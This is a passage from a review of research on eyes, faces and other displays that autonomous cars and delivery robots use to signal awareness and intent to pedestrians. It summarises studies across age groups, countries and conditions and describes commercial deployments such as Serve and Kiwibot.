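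*Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) compared adults with children aged 8 to 12. When the car's signal came on late, the children crossed later, even if the car had been slowing down gradually. Without a signal, they relied too heavily on gradual slowing as proof that the car would yield. A smile that appeared too early could be especially risky for children who time their crossing by the display.

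*How the Interface of Self-Driving Cars Influences the Road-Crossing Behavior* (Chen and Liu, 2024) has the most detailed comparison of age groups. In virtual reality, 34 children aged 11 to 12, 33 young adults and 31 people aged 65 or over decided when to cross one lane in front of a car. The researchers calculated each person's safety margin, the time left before the car arrives minus the time the person needs to walk across.

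| Display on the grille | Average margin, children | Average margin, aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Text ("Please proceed") | 1.68 s | 0.80 s |
| Text and a green figure | 1.39 s | 0.52 s |
| Moving green figure alternating with text | 1.40 s | −0.62 s |
| Green figure on a zebra crossing | 0.57 s | −0.60 s |
| The car's speed | 0.15 s | −0.03 s |
| None | 0.03 s | −0.78 s |

A negative margin means the person would still have been in the lane when the car arrived. With text, the children decided almost as fast as the young adults, but they needed about 2.1 seconds to walk across, compared with 1.6 for the young adults. The cars approached at a constant speed, so taking longer to decide reduced the margin. The figures therefore measure how quickly people could use a display more than how well they could tell whether a car would yield.

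None of the displays was a face, but the results for the animation are the most relevant to faces. The animation helped the children almost as much as text with a figure did, but the older adults did little better with it than with no display. They said it was hard to concentrate on a moving picture and a moving car at once. Turning eyes and nodding heads also require people to follow movement on a moving vehicle, so older adults may do better with a face that holds one expression, though researchers would have to test this.

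Older people may also be slower to doubt a display that goes wrong, as their ratings of the faulty light in Hensch's experiment suggest.

### Blind and low-vision pedestrians

A visual face gives a blind pedestrian no information. In an appendix to *Ghost on the Windshield*, Rouchitsas and Alm classified their windscreen character as offering no support for people with special needs and as able to address only one road user.

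People with low vision may be able to see that a car has eyes but not where they are pointing. Someone with 20/200 vision, the threshold for legal blindness in the United States, needs details to be about ten times larger than someone with normal sight does. With the 30 cm eyeball considered earlier, this person could tell which of two people standing side by side the eyes were pointing at only when the car was within about 10 m, a distance it covers in 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h.

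For blind pedestrians, the practical form of anthropomorphic design is a voice. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech to other kinds of signal. Colley's group has also tested cars that take the surrounding traffic into account before speaking messages such as "I'm stopping, you can cross".

Speech has the same problem with groups as an undirected light, because everyone within earshot hears "you". The problem gets worse when several cars play messages at once. Tran and colleagues report that when two cars arrived together in Colley's virtual street, some participants heard only one message or an echo. Traffic noise can also drown out a voice. A spoken message about the vehicle, such as "the car in the near lane has stopped", would be true for everyone who heard it, but a blind person would still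 have to know which lane it meant and whether anything was coming in the others.

In design sessions by Asha and colleagues, wheelchair users pointed out that street furniture and other pedestrians may block their view of a display. A row of standing people would be especially likely to hide a face placed low on the grille.

### Differences between countries

Designers often present faces as a way to communicate without language. Sejima, for example, proposed the domed eye partly because people from different cultures can interpret text and symbols differently. But all 30 participants who tested it were Japanese students, so the experiment can't show whether the eye works better across cultures.

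The study by Joisten and colleagues is more informative because it tested the same face in two countries. In both Germany and China, a walking figure had more consistent effects on willingness to cross and trust than a smile did. This does not support the idea that a smile works where a traffic symbol fails. But both countries use a walking figure on pedestrian lights, so participants already knew that symbol from crossing the road.

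Comparing separate national studies, such as those in Tokyo and Nottingham, is much less reliable, because differences in the design, road or instructions could explain different responses as easily as culture could.

Local driving habits may matter more than how people read faces. As in the earlier worked example, a car with the same eye display will probably stop in a city where most cars yield, but probably not in one where few do. Pedestrians in both cities could understand the eyes equally well and still be right to respond differently. A company that moved its cars from one city to the other would have to test them again.

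The research covers few of the places where this would matter. Tran and colleagues counted 173 papers with a first author in Germany, 82 in the United States and 64 in the Netherlands. China, Japan, Britain, Australia, Sweden and South Korea each had at least 20. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia had that many.

### Cyclists and other drivers

Cyclists and drivers often see an automated vehicle from the side or rear, where they can't see a face on its bonnet or windscreen. A cyclist riding straight on beside a car that is about to turn across the cycle path needs to know whether the car will wait, but may never see its front. In a queue, the vehicle ahead can hide the face even from people at the kerb.

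Colley and colleagues tested a display that avoids this problem. Forty people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality, using a real bicycle as cyclists and a steering wheel as drivers. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when it was yielding. In every role, people felt safer with the band, trusted the car more and found the situation less mentally demanding. But the car yielded in every situation tested, so the study couldn't show whether the band would make people overconfident.

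Unlike a band, which can look the same from every side, a face has a front. Designers could add eyes to the sides and rear, but all the pairs would have to look at the same person, or people would get conflicting signals. A driver who can see the face may also think its signal is meant for them. In another experiment by Hübner and colleagues, an automated vehicle encountered a pedestrian and a human driver at the same time. When it gave way to one, most participants in the other role mistakenly felt addressed. A smile meant for a pedestrian could similarly lead an oncoming driver to turn across the car's path.

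### Night, glare and rain

Only 13 papers in the 2026 review examined visibility, a category that includes darkness and blind spots. *Ghost on the Windshield*, which reports an experiment on an indoor monitor, lists the weather and time of day as unspecified. Outdoor tests have found problems that indoor tests miss. On a test track and on public roads, the sun and the viewing angle affected how well people could see light displays. Sunlight also affected visibility in the 2026 Tokyo test.

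Different kinds of face should fail in different conditions. A painted eyeball reflects sunlight, so it brightens with its surroundings, but it needs its own lighting at night. A screen is easy to see in the dark but harder to see in sunlight. A head shown behind the windscreen could be hidden by the kind of reflections that hid the driver in AlAdawy's photographs, and in rain it would also be behind water and moving wipers. Headlamp glare may hide eyes placed next to the lamps. Researchers have not yet compared these designs in the same weather.

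Darkness made the detection software for the Tokyo eyes unreliable, and it probably also makes pedestrians more likely to assume that the eyes are looking at them. In the dark, a pedestrian is therefore more likely to believe that the car has detected them when it hasn't.

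## Robot heads and eyes as signals of where a robot will go

When someone meets a mobile robot in a corridor or on a pavement, they usually have to decide which side to pass on. The robot moves at walking pace or slower, and both can slow down, move aside or change direction. Because they face each other, they pass cleanly if both move to their own right or both to their own left, but block each other if one goes right and the other goes left. A mistake mostly causes a few seconds' delay and some embarrassment, so a signal can be useful here even if it isn't reliable enough for a road crossing.

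Gaze is well suited to showing where a robot will go because people look where they are about to walk. A robot's movement also reveals its direction, and roboticists have methods for calculating what an observer can learn from it.

### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) called a robot's movement legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal after seeing only part of the path, and predictable if it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. These two properties can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two adjacent objects. A straight reach is efficient and predictable but ambiguous, while an early curve away from the wrong object is longer but more legible.

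Dragan's model assumes that the observer expects the robot to take a short route. Suppose the robot started at S and is now at Q. In the form used in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), the probability that it is heading for a goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − C\*(Q→G)) ÷ exp(−C\*(S→G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. C is the length of the path so far, and C\* is the length of the shortest possible route. The formula compares the length of a trip to G through the robot's current position with the length of a direct trip. The bigger the detour, the less likely it is that the robot is going to G.

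For example, suppose a robot crosses a lobby towards two doors in the far wall, 8 m ahead. One is 3 m to the left of its starting point and the other 3 m to the right, so each is 8.54 m away. The robot's destination is the left door. It could drive there in a straight line, or it could swing left early, to a point 3 m to the left and 4 m ahead of its starting point, and then drive directly forward to the door.

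| Distance travelled | Probability of the left door, direct path | Probability of the left door, early swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 m | 69% | 79% |
| 5 m | 91% | 96% |

After 2.5 m of the early swing, the robot is 6.18 m from the left door and 7.5 m from the right one. Compared with a direct route, going through this point adds 0.14 m to the trip to the left door and 1.46 m to the trip to the right door. Since exp(−0.14) is 0.87 and exp(−1.46) is 0.23, the probability that the robot is heading for the left door is 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.23), or 79%. The swing adds 0.46 m to the whole journey, about 5%.

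Researchers score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part, when the information is most useful. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) builds such a score into the software that plans a robot's movements.

The percentages depend on the unit of length. If the example used centimetres, the formula would make the observer practically certain of the left door after 2.5 m. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale that matches how strictly real people expect robots to take short routes. Experiments do support the general idea, though. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several in which legible movement conveyed a robot's goal better, and others in which it made people feel safer or trust the robot more.

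A robot's head can indicate where it will go before its path does. In the example, the path is uninformative at the start. If the robot turns its head left before setting off, and the observer believes that such turns correctly indicate the destination nine times out of ten, P(G) for the left door immediately rises from 50% to 90%. This would be most useful in a corridor, where a robot may drive straight down the middle until shortly before it has to choose a side, and has little room to exaggerate its path.

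### How people pass each other

*Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of how much gaze matters between people, based on 220 encounters in a corridor at the University of Texas at Austin. Two of the researchers walked straight towards oncoming pedestrians while looking where they were about to go, the opposite way, or down at a phone. A third recorded a conflict if a researcher and a pedestrian bumped into each other, brushed past each other or had to shift sideways.

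Conflicts occurred in 25% of encounters when the researcher looked where she was going, 48% when she looked the wrong way, and 28% when she looked at her phone. (The paper's text reports that the phone was significantly worse than an honest glance, but its table and conclusion contradict this, so the authors probably mislabelled the comparisons.)

Misleading gaze nearly doubled the number of conflicts. The absence of gaze made little difference, and Hart and colleagues suggest this may be because people take more care around someone who is looking at a phone. The observer could also see where the researchers were looking, which might have influenced what the observer counted as a conflict. Still, the result suggests that gaze influences people when it is present, but they can usually avoid conflicts without it.

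Robots may need head and eye signals more than people do. A person about to change direction shifts their weight and places their feet differently, whereas a wheeled robot can drive straight until it turns. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the same research, cites studies of these changes in human posture.

### A head on a screen against turn signals

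The Austin team's robots often came to a standstill in front of people in the computer science building, and the team had already tried LED turn signals on them. People didn't understand the lights until they had seen the robot use them once in an ordinary turn. The team then tested whether people would understand a head without first seeing the robot use it.

The researchers built a corridor 17.5 m long and 1.85 m wide from office partitions. A participant started at one end and a robot at the other, both midway between the walls. When they were 4 m apart, the robot signalled that it would move to its left, and at 2.75 m it began to move there. If they came within 1 m of each other as they crossed paths, the robot stopped and the researchers recorded a conflict. Each participant met the robot once, with one kind of signal.

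For one group, the robot had a 21.5-inch monitor showing an animated head, which turned 16.5° towards the robot's new lane. For the other group, the robot had no monitor, and a strip of LEDs blinked on the side towards the new lane. All 11 people in the LED group came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 in the head group.

If the two signals had been equally good, the chance of all eight clean passes falling in the head group would have been about 0.6%. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 16 people in the head group, the true conflict rate for the head could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The researchers also excluded 11 of their 38 participants, eight of whom had taken part before another participant's question, "What face?", revealed a software fault.

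The task was especially hard because the robot always went left, while pedestrians in North America usually keep right. In an earlier pilot test, people came into conflict with a robot every time it went left without a signal. The researchers chose the left so that people who avoided the robot would mostly be responding to its signal. A robot in everyday use could keep right and would need to signal less often.

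The head may also have worked better than the lights partly because it was on a large, bright monitor while the lights were on the robot's frame. An arrow on the same monitor would be a fairer comparison. The researchers can largely rule out the explanation that people took the lights as an instruction to move to that side themselves. In a separate test, a member of the group compared lights that marked the robot's own lane with lights that marked the lane the person should take. Conflict rates were about 90% and 80% respectively, and the difference was not significant.

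The head had disadvantages too. Its eyes didn't move separately, and it was on a flat screen, which makes gaze direction harder to judge. It also took 1.5 seconds to turn. A pedestrian walking at an average speed of 1.4 m/s and the robot moving at 0.75 m/s would close the gap from 4 m, where the head started turning, to 2.75 m, where the robot began to change lanes, in about 0.6 seconds. By then the head would have been little more than a third of the way round. It would still have been turning when the two were 1 m apart, 1.4 seconds after it started. In the team's earlier LED study the signal came at 7 m, which would have left 2.8 seconds before that point. The researchers shortened the distance because the sensor on their replacement robot was worse at detecting legs. A head that turned earlier or faster might have prevented more conflicts.

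### Why other comparisons favour lights and arrows

May and colleagues (2015) also compared gaze with indicator lights, but found the opposite. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) reports that people were more comfortable passing the robot, and understood its intended movement better, when it used the lights.

One experiment measured how comfortable people felt with the robot, while Hart and colleagues recorded whether people got out of its way. Their questionnaire showed no significant differences between the head and the lights, even though one group had far fewer conflicts.

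A head's advantage over lights could also depend on experience. Hart and colleagues deliberately tested people who had never seen the signal, and the advantage should be greatest for them. One demonstration was enough to teach people the lights, so the advantage might disappear by the second encounter. A head would then be more useful in an airport than in an office where the same people pass the robot every day.

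Other signals can be clearer than a robot's head or eyes. In *You Are In My Way*, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the humanoid robot Pepper with 33 people and found fewer conflicts when it pointed with its arm than when it used simulated gaze. An outstretched arm is bigger than a turned head, and a robot has fewer other reasons to point than to look. The same paper cites a study by Reinhardt and colleagues in which a robot without human features backed up slightly to show that it was giving way. Almost twice as many people understood that the robot was yielding when it backed up as when it only stopped and waited, though they were watching videos.

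A robot can also project its route onto the floor. In an online study by Hetherington and colleagues with 229 people, participants preferred projected arrows to flashing lights. *Communicating robot intentions* (Lopez Alaguero, Chirtoaca and colleagues, 2023) tested a projector that showed a mobile robot's intended movement to 30 participants. It raised usability by 6% and comfort by 12%. An arrow on the floor marks where the robot will be, so people don't have to infer its path from its gaze. Researchers have not yet compared a projected arrow with a physical, moving head in the same corridor.

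### Glances from a delivery robot

Arms and heads are impractical for a delivery robot on a pavement because they add weight and cost, and bad weather or vandals can break them. *Gaze-Cues of Humans and Robots on Pedestrian Ways* (Jakobowsky, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2023) therefore tested whether eyes alone would be enough to signal where a robot will go. Participants watched five-second videos of a woman, a Pepper robot or a six-wheeled delivery robot with eyes on a tablet coming towards them in a corridor. The eyes glanced left or right or stayed straight, and participants pressed a key to choose which side to move to.

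The analysis included 79 people in the first experiment, recruited through a German university course, and 128 in the second, all living in countries that drive on the left.

| Direction of the glance | Participants moved left, Germany | Participants moved left, left-driving countries |
|---|---|---|
| To the approaching figure's left | 59% | 69% |
| Straight ahead | 45% | 63% |
| To the approaching figure's right | 44% | 56% |

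A glance to the left should make people go to their own left, and a glance to the right should send them to their own right. If a robot glanced each way equally often, people would choose the matching side about 57% of the time in both samples, against 50% by chance. Local habit predicted people's choices at least as well. In the left-driving countries, 63% of choices were to the left when the eyes looked straight ahead, so a robot that always kept left and never glanced would do better than one that picked a side at random and signalled it with a glance.

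Glances helped most in Germany when they pointed left, against the local habit, raising the share of people who went left by 14 points. In the countries that drive on the left, a glance to the right raised the share who went right by only 7 points, to 44%, so most people still went the wrong way.

The effect was weak for the woman as well as for the robots. The type of figure made no significant difference in either experiment, and many participants chose the wrong side even when the woman glanced, perhaps because her eyes moved while her head and body kept facing forward. Participants often chose before they could have used the eyes or after the video had ended. The researchers discarded responses that came before two seconds or after five, which left 645 of the 1,185 trials in the first experiment.

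Hart's screen head turned as a whole and stayed turned, whereas these eyes glanced to the side and then returned to the centre, so someone who looked at the wrong moment would have missed the signal. That difference could explain much of the gap between the results, as could the difference between walking towards a real robot and pressing a key.

### Looking at the path or at the person

A robot's eyes can't look at its path and make eye contact at the same time, and people may like one kind of gaze but learn more about where the robot will go from the other. Neggers, Ruijten and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment with 67 participants around this conflict in *Effect of Robot Gazing Behavior on Human Comfort and Robot Predictability*. *Seeing Thru Walls* cites a study by Fischer in which people were more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact than when it looked at its goal.

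The studies that Hart and colleagues review suggest that looking at the path, rather than at the other person, conveys direction. Khambhaita and colleagues programmed a robot's head to turn towards where the robot would be four seconds later. With this head movement, people watching videos of the robot approaching a T-junction were significantly better at telling whether it would go left or right. In a virtual corridor, Lynch and colleagues had animated walkers make eye contact with participants whose path they were about to cross. The eye contact did not significantly help participants work out who would go where.

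*Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (2023) compared a robot that looked along its future path or glanced at the person with one that kept its head still. The glances lasted 0.2 or 0.53 seconds, timings taken from people walking. Thirty-six people walked past a real robot, and 233 judged simulated encounters online. Which gaze people preferred depended on the situation, such as whether the robot was coming down the corridor or out of a room. But the study measured how far people saw the robot as a social presence, not whether they could tell where it was going.

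One solution is for the robot to look first at the person and then where it is going. Yamashita and colleagues, whose work Jakobowsky and colleagues summarize, had a robot turn its head this way. People found its direction easier to recognize and felt that it had noticed them. The sequence signals awareness and intent separately, which a single look cannot do, but it takes longer. The head used in the Austin corridor would need three seconds to make two 1.5-second turns. In that time, a person and robot closing at 2.15 m/s would cover 6.5 m.

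### Eyes on industrial robots

In factories, collaborative robots, or cobots, work beside people without a safety fence, so workers need to know where a robot's arm will go next. The cobot Sawyer has a screen above its arm that can display a pair of eyes.

A face can interfere with this signaling. Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) compared human-like and plain designs of an industrial robot and found that the human-like one distracted people. It didn't increase their trust, and they rated the robot as less reliable. *Fostering trust in human-robot interaction via perspective-taking and anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly found that human-like design increased emotional distrust in an industrial simulation game, where people started to suspect the collaborative robot of bad intentions.

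Onnasch's group later tested whether eyes could direct people's attention. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt, 2023) compared arrows, human eyes and two designs of robot eyes on a computer screen. All four directed the attention of the 39 participants and were easy to read. The next step was to put abstract eyes on a real robot.

In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), 42 people predicted which of six coloured squares a Sawyer robot's arm would move to. The robot's screen showed eyes that looked at the target, arrows that pointed to it, or nothing. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the correct square earlier with the eyes than with no cue, but they didn't select it significantly faster. In the final block, they took 3.92 seconds with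 eyes, 3.95 with arrows and 4.18 with nothing.

Of the 28 participants who saw eyes or arrows, 20 said they had never or only sometimes used them to predict the target. Over six trials, participants looked at the screen nine or ten times and at the arm about 25 times. Only nine noticed that the eyes or arrows had pointed to the wrong square in two trials, so those errors couldn't have lowered the others' trust in the signals. Trust rose after the block that contained the errors.

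Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) then changed the procedure in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*. They told and showed participants beforehand that the eyes or arrows predicted the arm's target. The signals moved directly to the target and stayed there instead of briefly following the arm. They also exaggerated the difference between looking at near and far squares, because some participants had found accurate pointing hard to read. In two experiments with 42 people each, participants now predicted the target faster with reliable eyes than with no cue. After the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square, people responded more slowly for a while, then mostly recovered.

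Like the early swing in the lobby, the exaggerated eyes rely on the idea that a less accurate signal can be easier to interpret. But the researchers made all the changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the exaggeration and how much from telling people what the eyes meant. The earlier result suggests that the explanation was important, because without it the eyes drew people's attention to the target but most people didn't use them to predict the robot's movement.

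### Eyes that reflect what the robot is attending to

A worker may see that a robot is looking towards a group of objects but not know which one it has chosen. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by displaying a mirror image of the chosen object on each pupil. Krüger had earlier tested the technique on a fixed screen, but here the screen was on the moving head of a two-armed robot.

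Thirty-three people, mostly students and researchers in engineering and science, asked the robot to put a bottle or can on a red or white plate. In two thirds of the trials the robot made a planned mistake, either picking up the wrong object or heading for the wrong plate, and participants had to say "stop". Everyone used the robot both with the reflections and with plain eyes that looked in the same directions, and nobody explained the eyes to them.

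| Measure | Plain eyes | Mirror Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Felt able to follow the robot's information processing (average score) | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Time to stop it after it chose the wrong object | 5.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Time to stop it after it chose the wrong plate | 15.8 s | 14.6 s |

The times are measured from the start of the robot's task. People stopped the robot significantly earlier with the reflections, but individuals differed widely for the wrong plate. The eyes displayed the wrong plate long before the arm moved towards it, and some participants stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier than was usual with plain eyes. Three people doing this would lower the group average by 0.9 seconds, which is most of the improvement.

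Most of the others seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate but waited for the arm to move before they spoke. Krüger and colleagues suggest that the reflection shows what the robot is looking at but not why. The robot might be about to put the bottle there or only be checking the table. They expect people to act sooner after getting used to the robot, but didn't test this.

The technique would be harder to use for passing someone in a corridor. A bottle looks different from a can, but the floor on the left looks much like the floor on the right, so people would learn very little from a reflection of the robot's next position. A reflection of the approaching person would be recognizable up close and could show that the robot had detected them, but not which side the robot would pass on.

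### From corridors to streets

Some of these findings should apply to any pedestrian who meets a small robot. The signals worked better when they came before the movement, pointed clearly to one side and lasted long enough for people to see them. Distance also favours pavement robots, because people read their eyes from a few metres away, roughly the range at which laboratory measurements of gaze apply, whereas a car's eyes have to be readable from 20 m or more.

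A robot can also signal its direction to several people at once more easily than it can signal that it will stop for one of them. If a robot with a solid head looks to its left because it is going left, the signal is correct for everyone nearby, whether or not the robot has detected them, while "I will stop for you" is true only for the person it concerns. A flat screen loses part of this advantage because of the Mona Lisa effect, in which people standing in different places see the same on-screen gaze as pointing in different directions.

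These results apply much less to a car at a crossing. Cars usually follow the same line whether or not they will yield, so a pedestrian can't tell which a car will do from the shape of its path or from eyes that glance along it. The closest equivalent to the early swing is early, obvious braking. A signal that half of newcomers misread, like the head in Austin, would be far too unreliable for crossing a road.

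A factory can explain the eyes to every worker and let them practise, as happened in the 2026 experiments, but a company running robots on public pavements can't do that for everyone they pass. Its robots would probably avoid more conflicts by keeping to the side that local people already use, and could turn their heads or project an arrow only when they have to go the other way.

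## What companies have put on the street and what the rules allow

Companies have put faces on hundreds of pavement robots but on almost no cars that carry passengers. Tran and colleagues traced designs from research papers through patents and concept vehicles to machines in service, and examined the rules that govern them. In the papers, anthropomorphic designs were the third most common type, with 47 examples, far behind lights and screens and just ahead of sound (44) and projections onto the road (37). They make up about 9% of the design concepts in the review. Their yearly number peaked at 11 in 2023, so researchers have not lost interest in them.

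The share with human features changes once companies are involved:

| Stage | Entries in the review | Entries with eyes, a smile or other human features |
|---|---|---|
| Design concepts in research papers | 506 | 47 |
| Companies' concept cars | 29 | At least 3 |
| Passenger vehicles on the road | 10 | Emoji displays at most |
| Delivery robots in service | 4 | At least 2 |

Tran and colleagues describe a funnel in which researchers and designers try almost anything, companies deploy the few designs that survive everyday use and public scrutiny, and regulators write rules for fewer still. Delivery robots don't fit this pattern, although four entries are too few for the proportion to mean much.

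The three concept vehicles with human features are Jaguar Land Rover's, which has eyes; Semcon's, which has a smile; and Toyota's e-Palette, an automated shuttle with headlamps that look like eyes. Many people already see ordinary headlamps as eyes, so this is an easy way to give a vehicle a face. But unless something inside the lamp turns like a pupil, the lamp can't appear to look at anyone in particular, and it looks the same whether the shuttle is stopping or driving on.

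### What automated cars show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has the most elaborate signals in the April 2026 review. In 2020 it put an LED dome on its cars' roofs that displayed an identifier so riders could find their car. By 2023 the dome also showed yellow and green symbols that warned of people crossing or getting in and out, and it alerted cyclists when a door was about to open. Waymo has also added audio alerts for emergency crews, a melody that helps riders with low vision find the car and, in 2025, legally required reversing beeps.

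The symbol of a person crossing, shown on the roof dome, is probably the closest thing a robotaxi has to a pair of eyes, because it can show that the car has detected someone. A lit dome is also easier to see over other traffic than eyes on the bonnet. But the symbol doesn't indicate whom the car has detected, so a pedestrian at the kerb could see it when the car has stopped for someone else. Waymo also first used the dome to help passengers find their car, rather than to signal to pedestrians.

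Other companies show less. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, which operate in China, rely mainly on the car's movement, and WeRide uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local traffic habits. Tran and colleagues caution that public information about Chinese deployments is sparse, so some of these cars may have displays the review missed. Navya and Drive.ai experimented with text, symbols and emoji. An emoji can be a smiling face, so of the passenger vehicles in the review, theirs came closest to showing a face on the road.

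Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps, which show that the car is driving itself. A pedestrian who sees them learns that the person behind the wheel may not be watching the road, but not whether the car has detected her (awareness) or will stop (intent). In Lau's outdoor experiment, a steady light with this meaning did not lead people to cross earlier.

The absence of faces on robotaxis is weak evidence that faces don't work. A company could leave them off because motors break, because lamp rules restrict them, or because a smiling taxi would look ridiculous after a crash. But without faces on robotaxis, nobody has data from thousands of ordinary encounters with a face on a full-sized car. The largest road study, in Nottingham, filmed 276 pedestrians while the car displayed its face.

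### The eyes on Serve's robots

Postmates, an American delivery company, developed the pavement robot Serve, which Serve Robotics now operates. By January 2026 the robots were delivering food in cities including Los Angeles, Miami and Atlanta, according to ABC7 News (2026). In December, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported an expansion into neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

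The designers wanted the eyes to charm people and communicate with them. Fortune (2019) pointed out that people on a pavement use social cues to work out who will give way, and that a robot's intentions are harder to read. The robot's designer, Gadi Amit of NewDealDesign, agreed that "we haven't built that language with robots yet", and the firm started building one with eye contact. According to another Fortune article (2019), the team replaced an austere early version with one that resembled the film robot Wall-E, because Amit wanted something "lovable at first sight".

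In Popular Science's *Self-driving, burrito-carrying rovers are going to talk to us with their eyes*, Ali Kashani, then head of robotics at Postmates, explained how the company's robot signals to pedestrians. When the robot is about to turn, its eyes look left or right. When it is about to yield to a pedestrian, its eyes look down, its wheels point away from the person's path, and a ring of light on top slowly brightens and dims as if the robot were breathing. As Kashani described them, the eyes move according to what the robot plans to do.

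The code for turning should be fairly easy to understand, because people also look where they are going. The code for yielding is less obvious, because a person who looks down might be giving way, but might also be watching the pavement or avoiding eye contact while walking straight on. The yielding code also conflicts with the one on the Tokyo golf cart, whose eyes looked at a pedestrian when the cart was going to stop and away when it was not. Someone who had learned the Tokyo code could reasonably think a Serve robot with lowered eyes hadn't detected them. The wheels and the light ring might correct that mistake, but if people understand all three cues together, nobody can tell how much the eyes contributed.

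Serve's robot had a camera behind each eye. It also had six other cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers, so it could detect people its eyes weren't pointing at.

Accounts differ on what the eyes on the Serve delivery robot are for. Dezeen's *Postmates' delivery robot Serve is designed to be "lovable at first sight"* described them as communicating the robot's intentions. The designers' page, NewDealDesign's *Serve Robotics* (2019), describes the expressive eyes as part of how customers interact with the robot, while the light ring communicates movement, because people can see it from any direction. ABC7 News reported in 2026 that the big digital eyes and soft sounds were meant to make the robot look approachable.

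The company still maintains that the eyes convey intent. Jake Streeter, Serve's head of safety, writes that they "help signal intent in shared spaces", much as people rely on eye contact when they pass each other. But *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) is most concrete about the wheels. Early on, the company noticed that pedestrians worked out the robot's direction by watching its wheels pivot, as they would watch a person's head turn, and it says that steering on both axles makes this cue easy to see. Serve's web page *Our commitments to accessibility* lists lights and patterns of movement, but not eyes, as the cues that help sighted pedestrians see which way a robot is going.

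A robot has to turn its pivoting wheels to change direction, so a software error can't easily make them point one way while the robot goes the other, as it could with a display. But the wheels may pivot only just before the robot turns, which gives pedestrians little warning.

Braking gives even less warning. Streeter writes that the robots slow at roughly 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². A robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s would stop in 0.3 seconds, after travelling 20 cm. A pedestrian who waits to see it brake learns that it is yielding just before it stops. Eyes that look down two seconds earlier could save her an unnecessary sidestep, if she sees them and knows what they mean. If she misses them or doesn't understand them, she loses very little, because a robot that can stop within 20 cm is unlikely to hit her.

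### Hearts, winks and a request for help

Kiwibot, which began in Berkeley and now trades as Robot.com, put more emphasis on emotion. The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* describes robots that wink and flash heart-shaped eyes at passers-by. In a Kiwibot blog post with the slogan "we deliver emotions!", the company's design director introduced a rebranding as a way to "arouse more emotions" through the robot's eyes, sounds and movements. Kiwibot (2023) later wrote that the eyes and expressions are there to relate to people's emotions and create "friendly boundaries". Neither post describes a gaze that shows where the robot will go or whom it has detected.

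*Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that during a 2021 trial in Pittsburgh, the robot's screen also showed the words "Thank You", "Autonomous" and "Help" at specific times, along with shapes such as hearts that mimicked eyes. A passer-by can learn something useful about the robot's situation from "Help", but not from heart-shaped eyes. A "Thank You" after someone has let the robot pass is harmless, because nobody has to act on it.

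The robot was also very low, at about 45 by 45 by 31 cm. An adult standing 1 m away would look down at the screen at an angle of about 50°, and if the screen was upright, the eyes would appear at about 60% of their real height. In a crowd, other people's legs would hide the eyes. Kiwibot added a 1.22 m flag to make the robot visible from a distance, but the flag doesn't show what the robot will do.

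Coco's robots use lights, flags and operating sounds, and in the review they represent the alternative to a face. Comparing the two approaches would be easy in a city where both kinds of robot operate, but the comparison might not be fair because the companies' robots also differ in size, speed and how they avoid people.

Faces have since become a business asset. Tran and colleagues describe Kiwibot's plan to turn its robots into moving billboards after buying an advertising start-up. *Robot.com partners with Sodexo to roll out more sidewalk delivery robots* (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026) reports that the company has deployed more than 500 delivery robots and earns advertising revenue alongside delivery fees. An advertiser wants people to look at a robot for as long as possible, whereas people should be able to read a good signal of direction at a glance. The Nottingham face drew long looks,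 which would please an advertiser but may have slowed people down in the road.

### What passers-by do

People often make way for these robots on pavements. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, recorded 25 encounters with Serve's robots in West Hollywood. Eleven pedestrians veered, five slowed down or stopped, and nine did neither. With so few encounters, the true share who make way could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. People made bigger detours on narrow pavements and reacted most when a robot came straight at them.

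Marohn recorded the robots' speed, distance and direction but not what their eyes displayed, so the figures can't show whether anyone used the eyes. Serve programs its robots to yield to people, so most of the pedestrians would have had no need to move if they had known from the eyes that a robot was about to give way. But they may have moved anyway out of politeness, as people do for one another, or because a stopped robot was still in the way.

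Gehrke and colleagues reported more serious conflicts between delivery robots and people on campus paths at Northern Arizona University. Their study, *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*, is summarized by Weinberg and colleagues. The researchers measured the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and counted swerves and sudden stops. Many encounters were close enough that a collision was highly probable, and cyclists had slightly more trouble than pedestrians. A cyclist approaches a robot faster than a pedestrian does and so has less time to read anything on its front.

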